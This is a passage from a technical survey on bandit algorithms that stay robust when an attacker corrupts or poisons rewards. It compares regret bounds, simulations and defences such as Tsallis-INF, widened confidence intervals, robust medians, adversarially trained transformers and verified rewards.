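with $x$ chosen so that they add up to 1. After $t$ genuine rounds, an inferior arm's total loss is about $\Delta_i t$ above the best arm's, which makes its probability roughly $1/(\Delta_i^2 t)$. Over the whole run this comes to about $\log T/\Delta_i^2$ pulls, the order that logarithmic regret requires.

A short argument, which Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives in a general form, explains why corruption does limited harm. Let $R$ be the expected regret measured on the corrupted rewards and $P$ the expected number of pulls of inferior arms. Algorithms of this type satisfy $R \le \sqrt{AP}$, up to smaller terms, for some $A$ that is of order $K\log T$ for Tsallis-INF. Every inferior pull costs at least $\Delta$ in genuine reward, and the attacker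 can hide at most $2C$ of the total loss, so $R \ge \Delta P - 2C$. Combining the two inequalities gives $R^2 \le A(R+2C)/\Delta$, and therefore

$$R \le \frac{A}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2AC}{\Delta}} .$$

The regret grows only with the square root of the corruption. A tighter version of the bound replaces $K/\Delta$ with $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$. Under any attack, the regret on the observed rewards also stays below $4\sqrt{KT}+1$, which is about 12,650 for ten arms and a million rounds.

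Zimmert and Seldin had to assume a unique best arm but suspected that this was unnecessary, and Ito reports that he later proved similar bounds for tied arms. The running example has such ties, since the target's nine rivals are equally good. In that example, the attack of Xu and colleagues took control of UCB with a budget of about 80. If the constants in the Tsallis-INF theorem also hold for tied arms, any weak attacker with that budget could make Tsallis-INF recommend the target at most about 3,600 times in expectation.

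This is a guarantee about expected regret, and individual runs can be much worse. Lykouris and colleagues prove that for every learner with logarithmic expected regret on genuine rewards, there are attacks with budget $C$ that cause regret of order $C$ with constant probability, even when regret is measured on the observed rewards. Such a learner samples inferior arms so rarely that there must be a long stretch in which it hardly samples them. If an attacker makes the best arm look inferior before this stretch, the learner won't notice for a long time, even if the attacker then stops corrupting that arm. In expectation, runs in which the learner gains from the corruption can cancel out these losses.

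Liu and colleagues also object to the amount of computation, since the learner must solve a small optimisation problem in every round to a precision that depends on $T$. According to Zimmert and Seldin, a few steps of Newton's method are enough. In their simulations, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling when rewards were stochastic with means near one half. When the means shifted over time but the gaps between them stayed fixed, UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, but Tsallis-INF did not.

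### Regret on genuine and on observed rewards

The square-root bound applies to the corrupted rewards, and whether those matter depends on the application. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door. Its lower ratings are unusual, but the diners really did enjoy their meals less, so the learner should count the ratings as they are. For fake reviews and click fraud, the genuine rewards matter instead.

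Suppose again that one restaurant has a mean of 0.5 and the other nine have a mean of 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 10,000 can lower the best restaurant's ratings by 0.2 for 50,000 rounds, so that all ten look the same. Measured by the observed ratings, the expected regret for this period is zero. But a learner with no other information can only guess which restaurant is best. It guesses wrong nine times out of ten, so diners lose about 9,000 in total.

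No algorithm can therefore avoid regret of order $C$ on genuine rewards, even if it knows $C$. The two kinds of regret differ by at most $2C$, so Tsallis-INF's square-root bound implies one of order $C + \sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$, which has the best possible dependence on $C$. For observed rewards, the square-root bound is nearly the best possible. Ito proves a lower bound of order $K/\Delta + \sqrt{CK/\Delta}$, as long as this is below $\sqrt{KT}$. The attack used in the proof shrinks the gap between arms but leaves it large enough to cause observed regret, though too small for the learner to find quickly.

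### The bounds in numbers

The table evaluates the bounds on expected regret for the same example, with one good restaurant, nine worse ones and a million rounds. The sum $S = \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ is 45. The table omits constant factors, and "none" means the bound exceeds 200,000, the most any learner can lose. All rows except the last concern genuine rewards.

| Algorithm | Bound | $C=0$ | $C=100$ | $C=1{,}000$ | $C=10{,}000$ | $C=100{,}000$ |
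|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination layers | $S(KC+\log T)\log(KT)$ | 10,000 | none | none | none | none |
| BARBAR | $KC + S\log^2(KT)$ | 11,700 | 12,700 | 21,700 | 111,700 | none |
| BARBAT | $C + S\log T\log(KT)$ + a term without $T$ | 10,300 | 10,400 | 11,300 | 20,300 | 110,300 |
| SAMBA | $(K\log T + C)/\Delta$ | 700 | 1,200 | 5,700 | 50,700 | none |
| Tsallis-INF | $C + S\log T$ | 600 | 700 | 1,600 | 10,600 | 100,600 |
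| Tsallis-INF, observed rewards | $S\log T + \min\{C, \sqrt{CS\log T}\}$ | 600 | 700 | 1,400 | 3,100 | 8,500 |

The extra logarithm in the BARBAR and BARBAT bounds matters most when there is little corruption. As corruption grows, the coefficient of $C$ becomes the most important factor, and SAMBA's bound rises above BARBAT's at a budget of about 2,400.

The omitted constants can make a large difference. With its published settings and $\delta = 0.05$, BARBAR gives each restaurant about 10,600 ratings in the first epoch and four times as many in the second. By then more than half of the run is over, but BARBAR's gap estimates still cannot go below 0.25, and the true gap is 0.2. It therefore draws all ten restaurants equally often until the end and loses about 180,000 even without an attack. BARBAT also draws them equally often for the first 97% of the run.

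The theorem for Tsallis-INF has explicit constants and guarantees regret of at most about $3{,}100 + 4C$ on genuine rewards. Without an attack, ordinary UCB has a proven bound of about 240 in this example, because it uses the low noise.

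## What can be guaranteed if the attacker sees the arm first?

A strong attacker needs to falsify only the rewards the learner sees, so choosing arms at random no longer protects the learner. BARBAR, for example, pulls a bad-looking arm roughly the same number of times in every epoch, and a strong attacker has to falsify only the rewards from those pulls. The total corruption needed to hide the best arm therefore grows with the number of epochs, and so only logarithmically with $T$.

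Tsallis-INF has a similar weakness because it divides each observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm. If the best arm has probability 0.01 and the attacker changes its reward from 0.5 to 0 on one draw, the change adds 50 to the arm's estimated total loss.

Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, consider the strong attacker the more realistic of the two, because a malicious user sees the app's recommendation before giving feedback. Because this attacker sees the arm first, Wang and colleagues do without randomness in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Their learner assumes that the attacker may have spent the whole budget on any arm, and keeps exploring until such an attack could not change the ranking.

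### Wider confidence intervals

Suppose first that the learner knows the budget $C$. It runs active arm elimination, but with the wider confidence radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pulls per arm so far. It drops an arm once its average is more than two radii below the highest.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of an arm's genuine rewards is always within the first term of the true mean. The attacker can change the sum of those rewards by at most $C$, and so the average by at most $C/N$, which the second term covers. The true mean therefore stays inside the interval, whatever the attacker saw before acting, and the learner never drops the best arm.

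Lykouris and colleagues had proposed the same widening for weak attackers with a known budget. Their analysis required a number of pulls proportional to $C/\Delta_i^2$ to drop an inferior arm. Wang and colleagues show that the learner needs only

$$N = \frac{64\log(2KT/\delta)}{\Delta_i^2} + \frac{8C}{\Delta_i}.$$

By then noise and corruption have each shifted the averages by at most $\Delta_i/8$, so the best arm's recorded average is at least $\mu^\star - \Delta_i/4$, where $\mu^\star$ is its true mean. Subtracting two radii, which total at most $\Delta_i/2$, gives a threshold for dropping an arm of at least $\mu^\star - 3\Delta_i/4 = \mu_i + \Delta_i/4$. Arm $i$'s recorded average is at most $\mu_i + \Delta_i/4$, so it can't be above the threshold.

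Each of these pulls loses $\Delta_i$, so the gap cancels in the corruption term, and the total regret is of order

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + KC .$$

In the running example, an attacker who set the rivals' ratings to zero took control of UCB with a budget of 63. Suppose the learner allows for that budget and, since the ratings have little noise, uses $\beta(N)$ as the first term of the radius. The learner is certain to drop the target once $\beta(N) + 63/N$ is at most 0.05, a quarter of the gap, which takes about 1,820 passes through the restaurants. Its regret is then at most about 360, compared with almost 200,000 for UCB under attack.

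This protection increases the learner's loss even if nobody attacks. When the averages equal the true means, the learner needs about 810 passes to drop the target and loses about 160, while ordinary UCB loses at most about 27.

### Why the loss grows with the number of arms

No learner can avoid the term $KC$. Wang and colleagues prove this with $K$ noiseless problems and credit the result to earlier work by Bogunovic and colleagues on linear bandits. In each problem, a different arm always gives a reward of $\epsilon$ and the others give zero. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to zero. This uses $\epsilon$ of the budget $C$, so the attacker can hide $C/\epsilon$ pulls.

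During the first $(C/\epsilon)(K/2)$ rounds, at least half of the arms get no more than $C/\epsilon$ pulls each. If the good arm is one of them, the learner has seen only zeros and can't know which arm it is. It has lost $\epsilon$ in every round except its pulls of the good arm, or at least

$$\frac{C}{\epsilon}\left(\frac K2 - 1\right)\epsilon = C\left(\frac K2 - 1\right).$$

With ten arms, a budget of 100 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the attacker can hide the good arm for 2,500 rounds, and the learner loses 400 in reward.

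A weak attacker with the same budget would have to use $\epsilon$ of it in every round, so it could hide the arm for only $C/\epsilon$ rounds, fewer by a factor of $K/2$.

### If the learner doesn't know the budget

A learner that allows for a budget of 63 has no guarantee against an attacker who exceeds that budget. The simplest remedy is to always assume a budget of $\sqrt{T/K}$. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any attack within that budget. For ten arms and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 3,200 and the assumed budget is 316, above which there is no guarantee.

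To make this transition more gradual, Wang and colleagues divide the run into phases, each twice as long as the one before. The learner computes separate averages for each phase. The assumed budget starts at a cap and later halves from phase to phase. It eventually falls below the true budget, and the attacker may then be able to make the learner drop the best arm.

Suppose this happens in a phase of $L$ rounds. Every arm still in use gets at least $L/K$ pulls, so the attacker can shift its average by at most $CK/L$. The best of the arms that survive is therefore worse than the true best arm by at most about $2CK/L$. Only about $\log_2 C$ phases remain, because the assumed budget halves each time, and together they contain on the order of $CL$ rounds. The loss from the mistake is of order

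$$\frac{2CK}{L}\cdot CL = 2KC^2 .$$

Later mistakes add less regret because longer phases make the averages harder to shift. The total regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

Their other method runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of the elimination learner, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A coordinating algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one yields the most reward. Here, each copy stops eliminating arms after $T/K$ pulls per arm, which gives it regret of order $\sqrt{KT(\log T + C)}$. This guarantee is weaker than the one with $KC$, but its square-root dependence on $C$ gives the combined learner a better bound.

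The regret bound depends on the coordinator. It is of order $KC\sqrt T$ with CORRAL, an algorithm designed for combining bandit learners, and of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ with EXP3.P, a variant of Exp3. Both coordinators choose copies at random and learn from rewards that the attacker may have falsified. The short published argument applies a general theorem on model selection without discussing this, so these two bounds are less certain than the others.

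### Why low regret without an attack limits robustness

Against weak attackers, Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret plus a term of order $C$ without knowing $C$. Wang and colleagues show that nothing similar is possible against strong attackers. Suppose a learner guaranteed regret of at most

$$(\log T)^a + C^b$$

for every $C$ and some fixed $a$ and $b$. Without an attack its regret would be at most $(\log T)^a$, and a strong attacker with a budget of that order can make the regret of such a learner linear. But with $C$ of order $(\log T)^a$, the guarantee would limit regret to order $(\log T)^a + (\log T)^{ab}$, which is far below linear. No such guarantee can therefore hold.

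The same argument applies to a guarantee of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$. An attack with a budget of order $T^\alpha$ can cause linear regret, so $T^{\alpha\beta}$ must be at least of order $T$, which means $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. If a learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$ without an attack, the term in $C$ must therefore be at least of order $C^2$, as it is for the phased algorithm. For a guarantee of the form $T^\alpha C^\beta$, the exponent $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$.

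The known-budget bound is consistent with this. A learner that allows for a budget $C$ explores so much that it can lose on the order of $KC$ even when nobody attacks, and an attacker with a much larger budget can still defeat it. A company could allow for a budget larger than $\sqrt{T/K}$, but its learner would then do worse when there is no attack.

The table compares the guarantees. The last column gives the budget at which each bound reaches 200,000, the most a learner can lose in the earlier example with one good restaurant, nine worse ones and a million rounds. These budgets assume that all omitted constants and logarithmic factors equal 1.

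| Attacker | Does the learner know $C$? | Order of regret | Budget at which the bound is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Not needed (Tsallis-INF) | $C + \sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ | 200,000 |
| Strong | Yes (wider intervals) | $KC + \sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ | 20,000 |
| Strong | No (phases) | $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ | 140 |
| Strong | No (copies with EXP3.P) | $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ | 40 |
| Strong | No (copies with CORRAL) | $KC\sqrt T$ | 20 |

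In theory, the EXP3.P version has a better bound than the phased algorithm when $C$ grows faster than $T^{4/9}$, and it can tolerate budgets up to almost $T^{2/3}$. At a million rounds, however, both bounds become useless at budgets well below those where the EXP3.P bound is better.

### A simulation with large budgets

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten arms with yes-or-no rewards and means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB until a budget of 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 ran out. According to the paper, the learners with wider intervals had sublinear regret when they knew the budget, while Lykouris and colleagues' fast and slow copies did poorly. Among the learners that didn't know the budget, only the coordinated copies still had sublinear regret at a budget of 9,000. In another test with a larger gap between the best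 arm and the rest, the phased algorithm also had sublinear regret.

The result for known budgets is hard to reconcile with the published elimination rule. If the learner drops nothing, each arm gets 20,000 pulls. With $C = 9{,}000$, two confidence radii then add up to more than 0.9, and they were wider earlier in the run. The largest gap between the arms is 0.45, and by that point the attacker can widen it by at most another 0.45. The rule could therefore hardly have dropped any arm, and the regret of a learner that rotated through all ten would have grown linearly to about 45,000. The simulations may have used narrower intervals than the theorem does.

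The unknown-budget theorems give no useful guarantee for these tests either, because at a budget of 3,000 all their bounds exceed 90,000, the most a learner could lose. The results show how the learners perform against one attack, which was designed to target UCB rather than them.

### What this means for fake records

An attacker who adds fake records never uses its budget on ratings that the learner doesn't see, so the guarantees for weak attackers don't apply. Wang and colleagues do not consider fake records, but their wider intervals also work against this attack.

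Suppose an arm has $m$ genuine records and $n$ fake ones, $N = m + n$ in all. Let $F$ be the sum of the distances between the fake rewards and the arm's true mean. The genuine rewards contribute an error of at most $m\beta(m)$ to the total, and the fake ones at most $F$. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| \le \frac{m\,\beta(m) + F}{N} \le \beta(N) + \frac FN ,$$

because $m\beta(m)$ increases with $m$. If the total deviation of all the fakes is at most $C$, a radius of $\beta(N) + C/N$ is therefore wide enough. Fake records can only increase an arm's record count and so narrow its interval, which means that the limit on genuine pulls of inferior arms still holds.

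Under Simultaneous Injection in the running example, the 5,800 fake zeros had a total deviation of about 2,900, so $KC = 29{,}000$, about 3% of $T$. A learner that allowed for that much deviation would be certain to drop the target after about 61,800 passes, or 618,000 rounds. Diners would lose at most about 12,400, instead of nearly 200,000. If one restaurant were good and nine were worse, diners would lose about 111,000 over the same number of passes, so the protection would be much weaker.

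The company also has to know how much corruption to allow for. Suppose it can limit the number of fake ratings to 5,800 but can't limit their values. On a scale from 0 to 1, each fake rating can be off by as much as 1, so the company must set $C$ to 5,800, and the learner might not drop the target before the run ends. Even if the learner recommended all ten restaurants equally often to the end, its regret in the running example would be only 20,000, because nine of them are equally good.

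If the company doesn't know the budget, $KC^2$ is about 84 million and the phased algorithm guarantees nothing. Its guarantee is slightly better against the early attack with two small batches, whose 180 zeros have a total deviation of 90. In that case $KC^2$ is 81,000, less than half of what UCB would lose.

### Thompson sampling with an allowance for corruption

The same allowance can go into the draws of Thompson sampling. Xu and colleagues draw arm $i$'s number from a normal distribution with mean

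$$\frac{S_i + \bar C}{N_i + 1}$$

and variance $1/(N_i+1)$, where $S_i$ is the sum of the arm's recorded rewards and $\bar C$ the budget that the learner allows for. This assumes that the attacker has subtracted $\bar C$ from every arm, much as maximum offset UCB assumes the worst about redirected pulls. An attacker can no longer make the best arm look worse than it is. Raising an inferior arm's rewards still attracts pulls, but each pull shrinks both the effect of the false rewards and the arm's allowance.

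With $\bar C \ge C$, the expected regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\bar C + K .$$

If the budget $C$ is unknown, Xu and colleagues set $\bar C = \sqrt{T\log K/K}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, the guarantee covers only budgets up to about 480.

The order notation hides a very large constant. The proof multiplies each arm's logarithmic term by $72(e^{64}+5)$, and $e^{64}$ is about $6\times10^{27}$, so the theorem gives no useful number for any real system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is large but argue from simulations that the algorithm does much better in practice. With five arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 25, their learner lost reward early on and then mostly chose the best arm, while UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling rarely found it. When the learner didn't know the budget, its regret rose sharply once the attacker's budget passed a threshold, as the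 theory predicts.

### Accepting a fixed loss

A learner can also tolerate any sublinear budget without knowing it, if the designer accepts linear regret in advance. Zuo aims for a total reward of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,T\mu^\star - o(T),$$

measured by the true means. His *smoothed myopic response* gives every arm except the one with the highest average a fixed probability $\rho = \varepsilon/K$ in each round. This is ε-greedy with an exploration rate that never falls.

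By round $t$, every arm has been pulled at least about $\rho t/2$ times, so the attacker can shift an arm's average by at most $2C/(\rho t)$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $T$, this shift eventually becomes too small to make a worse arm look best.

In the running example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each rival gets at least about 10,000 random recommendations. To bring all nine rivals' averages down to the target's, an attacker must lower the rating from each of those recommendations by 0.2, for a total of about 18,000, whereas a budget of 63 was enough to defeat UCB.

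However, the learner still makes random recommendations when there is no attack. With one good restaurant and nine worse ones, it chooses a worse one in 9% of rounds and loses 18,000 in reward over a million rounds, whereas UCB's proven bound on this loss is about 240. Earning 90% of the best possible reward is also a weaker result than it sounds, because an app that always recommended the target would still earn 60%.

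Recovery can also be slow. In Zuo's simulation, the better of two arms had a mean of 0.5 and the other 0.2, and the attacker changed the better arm's first 1,000 rewards of 1 to 0. The attack lasts for about 2,000 pulls of that arm, and it then takes about 1,300 pulls with unaltered rewards to bring the arm's average back above 0.2. At $\rho = 0.1$, these 3,300 pulls would take about 33,000 of the 100,000 rounds. Zuo found that more exploration helped the learner identify the better arm sooner but reduced its long-run reward.

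His other method, *quantal response*, chooses each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat\mu_i/\hat\mu^\star}$, where $\hat\mu^\star$ is the highest average. An arm with an average close to the highest therefore gets far more pulls than one with a very low average. The algorithm as printed sets $\lambda = 2\ln(K/\varepsilon)$, but the proof uses $\lambda = 2K/\varepsilon$. For ten arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof's value is 200, and an arm whose average the attacker has pushed to zero might get a probability of only about $10^{-88}$. The theorem holds for sufficiently large $T$, so in this case it would require an impossibly long run.

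### Do robust algorithms work only against weak attackers?

Zuo's claim that "obtaining a sublinear regret is impossible when the adversary is strong" is true of a single learner that must withstand every sublinear budget. A learner with a reliable limit on the budget $C$ can keep regret sublinear by using wider intervals, provided $KC$ is a vanishing share of $T$. Without such a limit, the phased algorithm still has sublinear regret as long as $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

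Elimination layers, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF have guarantees only against weak attackers, but some other robust algorithms also cover strong ones. Wang and colleagues trace the first bandit algorithms with guarantees against strong attackers to work by Bogunovic and colleagues in 2020 on a more general model. Those results give looser bounds when applied to ordinary bandits, but they predate several of the attacks on UCB.

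## Do robust averages or verified rewards help?

If 5% of an app's ratings are false for as long as it runs, the total corruption grows in proportion to $T$, and none of the defences described so far guarantees sublinear regret. Ratings can be corrupted even without an attack. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) cites estimates that 1% to 30% of survey answers are careless, most often 8% to 12%. A learner can respond by replacing the ordinary average with one that a minority of false ratings can't move far, or by verifying some of the rewards.

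### Averages that resist extreme values

Suppose that a restaurant has ten ratings, eight genuine ones averaging 0.5 and two fake zeros:

0, 0, 0.38, 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.51, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62.

The ordinary average is 0.40. The *median*, halfway between the fifth and sixth ratings, is 0.475. The 20% *trimmed mean* drops the two lowest and two highest ratings and averages the other six, which gives 0.467. Niss and Tewari also study the *shorth mean*, which here averages the eight ratings that lie closest together. Those eight are the genuine ratings, so it gives exactly 0.5.

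If the system accepted any number and the two fakes were −100 each, the ordinary average would drop to −19.6, but the other three would not change. But if six of the ten ratings were zeros, the median would be zero too.

Robust averages can also be inaccurate on uncorrupted data. An option that fewer than half of users click on has a median of 0, so click rates of 0.3 and 0.4 give the same median. A 10% trimmed mean would turn a click rate of 0.3 into 0.25. It would turn any rate of 0.1 or less into 0, because it would discard all the clicks.

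### Putting the median into UCB

*Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) replaces UCB's average with the median. According to Niss and Tewari, the paper's guarantee bounds regret on the genuine rewards. It requires normally distributed rewards and false values of limited size, although the learner doesn't need to know the limit.

Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, removed the limit on the size of the corruption. In each round of their model, with a fixed probability $\rho$ that doesn't depend on what the learner has done, the attacker can change the reward by any amount. They point out that the median alone doesn't protect UCB against this attacker. With probability $\rho$, the attacker can falsify the first reward from the best arm. If the false value is low enough, the exploration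 bonus will never make up for it, so UCB won't collect the rewards that would correct the median.

Their algorithm, *med-E-UCB*, therefore forces some exploration by making sure every arm has had about $b\log t$ pulls by round $t$, for some constant $b$. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the largest median plus bonus. Their other algorithm, ε-greedy with medians, needs no extra exploration because it already tries every arm at random.

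Both algorithms have regret of order $\log T$ if there is a unique best arm and $\rho$ is below a threshold. For normally distributed rewards the threshold is

$$\rho < \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{4\sigma}\right) - \frac12 ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With a gap of 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold is 19%. Suppose that one restaurant has a mean of 0.5, nine have a mean of 0.3, and a tenth of all ratings are false. With settings chosen to suit this example, the theorem limits med-E-UCB's expected regret to about 9,700 in a million rounds. The total corruption could be arbitrarily large, so no guarantee based on a budget would apply.

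In Guan and colleagues' simulations, ten arms had means from 2 to 20 and a noise level of 1. Whenever it could, the attacker lowered the best arm's reward, or raised any other arm's, by a random amount of up to 1,800. Over 100,000 rounds, only the two new algorithms had logarithmic regret, even with $\rho = 0.3$, which is above the threshold of 19% for these arms. Exp3, UCB with medians and UCB with trimmed means all had linear regret or did much worse. The trimmed means probably failed because the researchers trimmed a share equal to $\rho$. By chance, an arm will often have slightly more false rewards than that, and a single remaining value of several hundred is enough to badly distort the average.

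They also ran the algorithms on real radios, which chose among five channels while a jammer disrupted some transmissions. After 2,000 rounds, both algorithms were using the best channel almost all the time.

### A false share that never fades

Niss and Tewari study a stronger attacker, who sees the chosen arm and knows all past and future genuine rewards. The only limit is that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each arm's rewards may be false at any time. If the learner trims a share $\alpha \ge \varepsilon$ from each end of an arm's $n$ rewards, then with probability at least $1 - 4/t^2$ the error of the trimmed mean is at most

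$$\frac{\sigma}{1-2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{4\log t}{n}} + 4\alpha\sqrt{6\log t}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the arm collects rewards, but the second does not. The second term accounts for false rewards that are too moderate for the learner to trim. These lie between genuine rewards, so they can be no further from the mean than the most extreme genuine reward, and the term uses a conservative bound on that distance. In the running example, if $\alpha$ is 5%, the second term is 0.20 at a million rounds, as large as the gap between the target and its rivals. It stays below half the gap only if $\alpha$ is below about 2.6%. The actual error can be much smaller. If 5% of a rival's ratings are zeros, the 5% trimmed mean is only about 0.01 too low.

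The learner *crUCB* adds an exploration bonus of $\frac{\sigma}{1-2\alpha}\sqrt{4\log t/N_i}$ to the trimmed mean or the shorth mean. It must be given upper bounds on the share of false rewards and on the noise. If the share of false rewards is small enough, crUCB's regret on the genuine rewards is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The requirement that the share be small is unavoidable, because a permanent share of false rewards can hide a small gap between options forever. Suppose that users click on one option half the time and on each of nine others 40% of the time, and that the attacker can replace each reward with probability 0.1. Making every replacement for the best option a non-click lowers its observed click rate to $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Making nine tenths of the replacements for each other option clicks, and the rest non-clicks, raises its rate to $0.36 + 0.09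 = 0.45$. All ten options now produce statistically identical data, so the learner can only guess. On average, it picks a worse option in nine rounds out of ten and loses 0.1 clicks each time. The loss is 90,000 clicks in a million rounds and grows in proportion to $T$.

In general, an attacker with this power can make two arms indistinguishable if their reward distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For yes-or-no rewards, that distance is the gap in means. With normally distributed ratings and $\sigma = 0.1$, an attacker can hide a gap of only about 0.028 if 10% of each arm's ratings are false. To hide the running example's gap of 0.2, about 41% of the ratings must be false for both the target and its rivals.

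Given enough ratings, the median ranks the target and its rivals correctly up to that same 41%, which is the best possible here. The ordinary average fails at 17%, when false ratings of 0 have lowered the rivals' averages to 0.417 and false ratings of 1 have raised the target's to the same level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median therefore more than doubles the share of false ratings that a learner can withstand. But no valid rating can move the ordinary average very far, so the difference is smaller in systems that check the range of their data than in Guan and colleagues' simulations, which used changes of up to 1,800.

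### Why the share must be limited for each arm

After a million rounds of Zeng and colleagues' Simultaneous Injection, fake ratings make up only 0.6% of all ratings but 65% of each rival's. Each rival has 346 genuine ratings and about 640 fake zeros, so its median is zero. Trimming 5% of the ratings from each end gives a mean of about 0.16, slightly lower than the ordinary average of 0.175, and trimming about 35% or more from each end gives zero.

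Using the median even makes this attack easier, because 347 zeros per rival are enough to bring the median down to zero. With 693 records, the rival's exploration bonus is at most 0.042 for the rest of the million rounds, which is too small for UCB to choose the restaurant again.

A strong attacker who sets every rival's rating to zero falsifies only 126 ratings in a million, or 0.013% of the data, but these are all the ratings the rivals have. A platform that removes 99% of fake reviews overall could therefore still have restaurants whose records are mostly fake, especially restaurants the learner has stopped recommending.

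Niss and Tewari's condition rules this out because it applies to each arm separately and at all times. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first 19 rewards from every arm must be genuine, which also excludes attacks that begin with the first few ratings. Guan and colleagues' attacker can falsify the first reward but can't choose when the opportunities arise, so the false share of each arm's rewards settles near $\rho$ as the arm collects more. Both models describe careless survey answers better than fake reviews of chosen competitors. In Niss and Tewari's own simulations, which used the short runs typical of educational experiments, crUCB could outperform UCB, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF even when random false rewards exceeded the permitted share.

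### A learner trained on falsified feedback

Researchers can train a neural network to choose well despite false rewards, instead of designing a robust average by hand. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small network of the same type as GPT-2, trained on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a history of choices and rewards. After this training, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new problem only through the history in its input, which is called in-context learning.

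They trained the network further on 200 bandit problems at once, each with an attacker that was learning to reduce the network's true reward. The network saw the falsified histories, but its training label was the arm that was really best. They call the result AT-DPT, where "AT" stands for "adversarially trained".

Each test problem had five arms with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, normal noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, and 500 rounds. In each round, with probability 0.4, the attacker added to the reward an amount that depended only on the arm. A penalty during training discouraged the attacker from using five amounts whose Euclidean norm exceeded 3. The table shows regret on the genuine rewards, averaged over ten runs. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

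| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT without the extra training | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 102.9 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 104.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| crUCB with trimmed means | 82.5 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

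The two robust algorithms barely improved on the ordinary ones against trained attackers, even after the researchers tuned them. Robust Thompson sampling adds an allowance for corruption to its draws. The recommended allowance is about 120 when the budget is known and 12.7 when it isn't, but both values made the algorithm do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, so the researchers used 0.5. They also changed crUCB's bonus because, when the original version trimmed an arm's only reward, it counted the average as zero and tended to abandon the arm.

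This test was well outside the range of either algorithm's theory. With a false share of 40%, trimming that share from each end discards four fifths of the data, and the lasting error term is far larger than any gap between the arms. For robust Thompson sampling, five arms and a corruption budget of 120 give $KC = 600$, more than the number of rounds. The comparison therefore shows that these guarantees don't extend to heavy corruption, but it gives little evidence of how the algorithms handle a false share of 2% or 5%.

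AT-DPT also had information the other learners lacked. The true means in its training lay between 0 and 1, so an arm that appears to average 1.5 must have false rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that this knowledge explains part of AT-DPT's advantage. The attackers were also not especially strong. A random attack hurt AT-DPT more than the attacker trained against it did, and Thompson sampling did worse against the attacker trained on AT-DPT than against the one trained on Thompson sampling.

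A second experiment used attackers that could adapt to the history of the run. Against one of these, the AT-DPT from the first experiment had a regret of 88.1, about the same as crUCB's 85.1. It had done well against familiar attacks but had little protection against this new type. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this regret to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. The method has no proven bound, and it requires training problems with known best arms. When 30% of the training labels gave the second-best arm instead of the best, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

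### Paying to see the true reward

Rangi and colleagues use a zeroing attack to show how little contamination is enough to defeat an ordinary learner. Because no robust average works if nearly all of an arm's rewards are false, they let the learner pay in any round to receive the true reward of the arm it pulls. The attacker may falsify every reward except these verified ones.

Their simplest defence, *Secure-ETC*, is an explore-then-commit algorithm. It verifies every reward while it looks for the best arm, until the probability of choosing the wrong one is at most $1/T$, and then pulls the chosen arm for the rest of the run. It ignores all later rewards, so falsifying them has no effect.

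A wrong choice could cost on the order of $T$, but with a probability of $1/T$ it adds only a constant to the expected regret. Reaching that level of confidence takes a number of verified rewards of order $\log T/\Delta_i^2$ for each inferior arm, and each of those pulls loses $\Delta_i$. The expected totals are therefore of order

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}\ \text{ verifications}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\ \text{ regret.}$$

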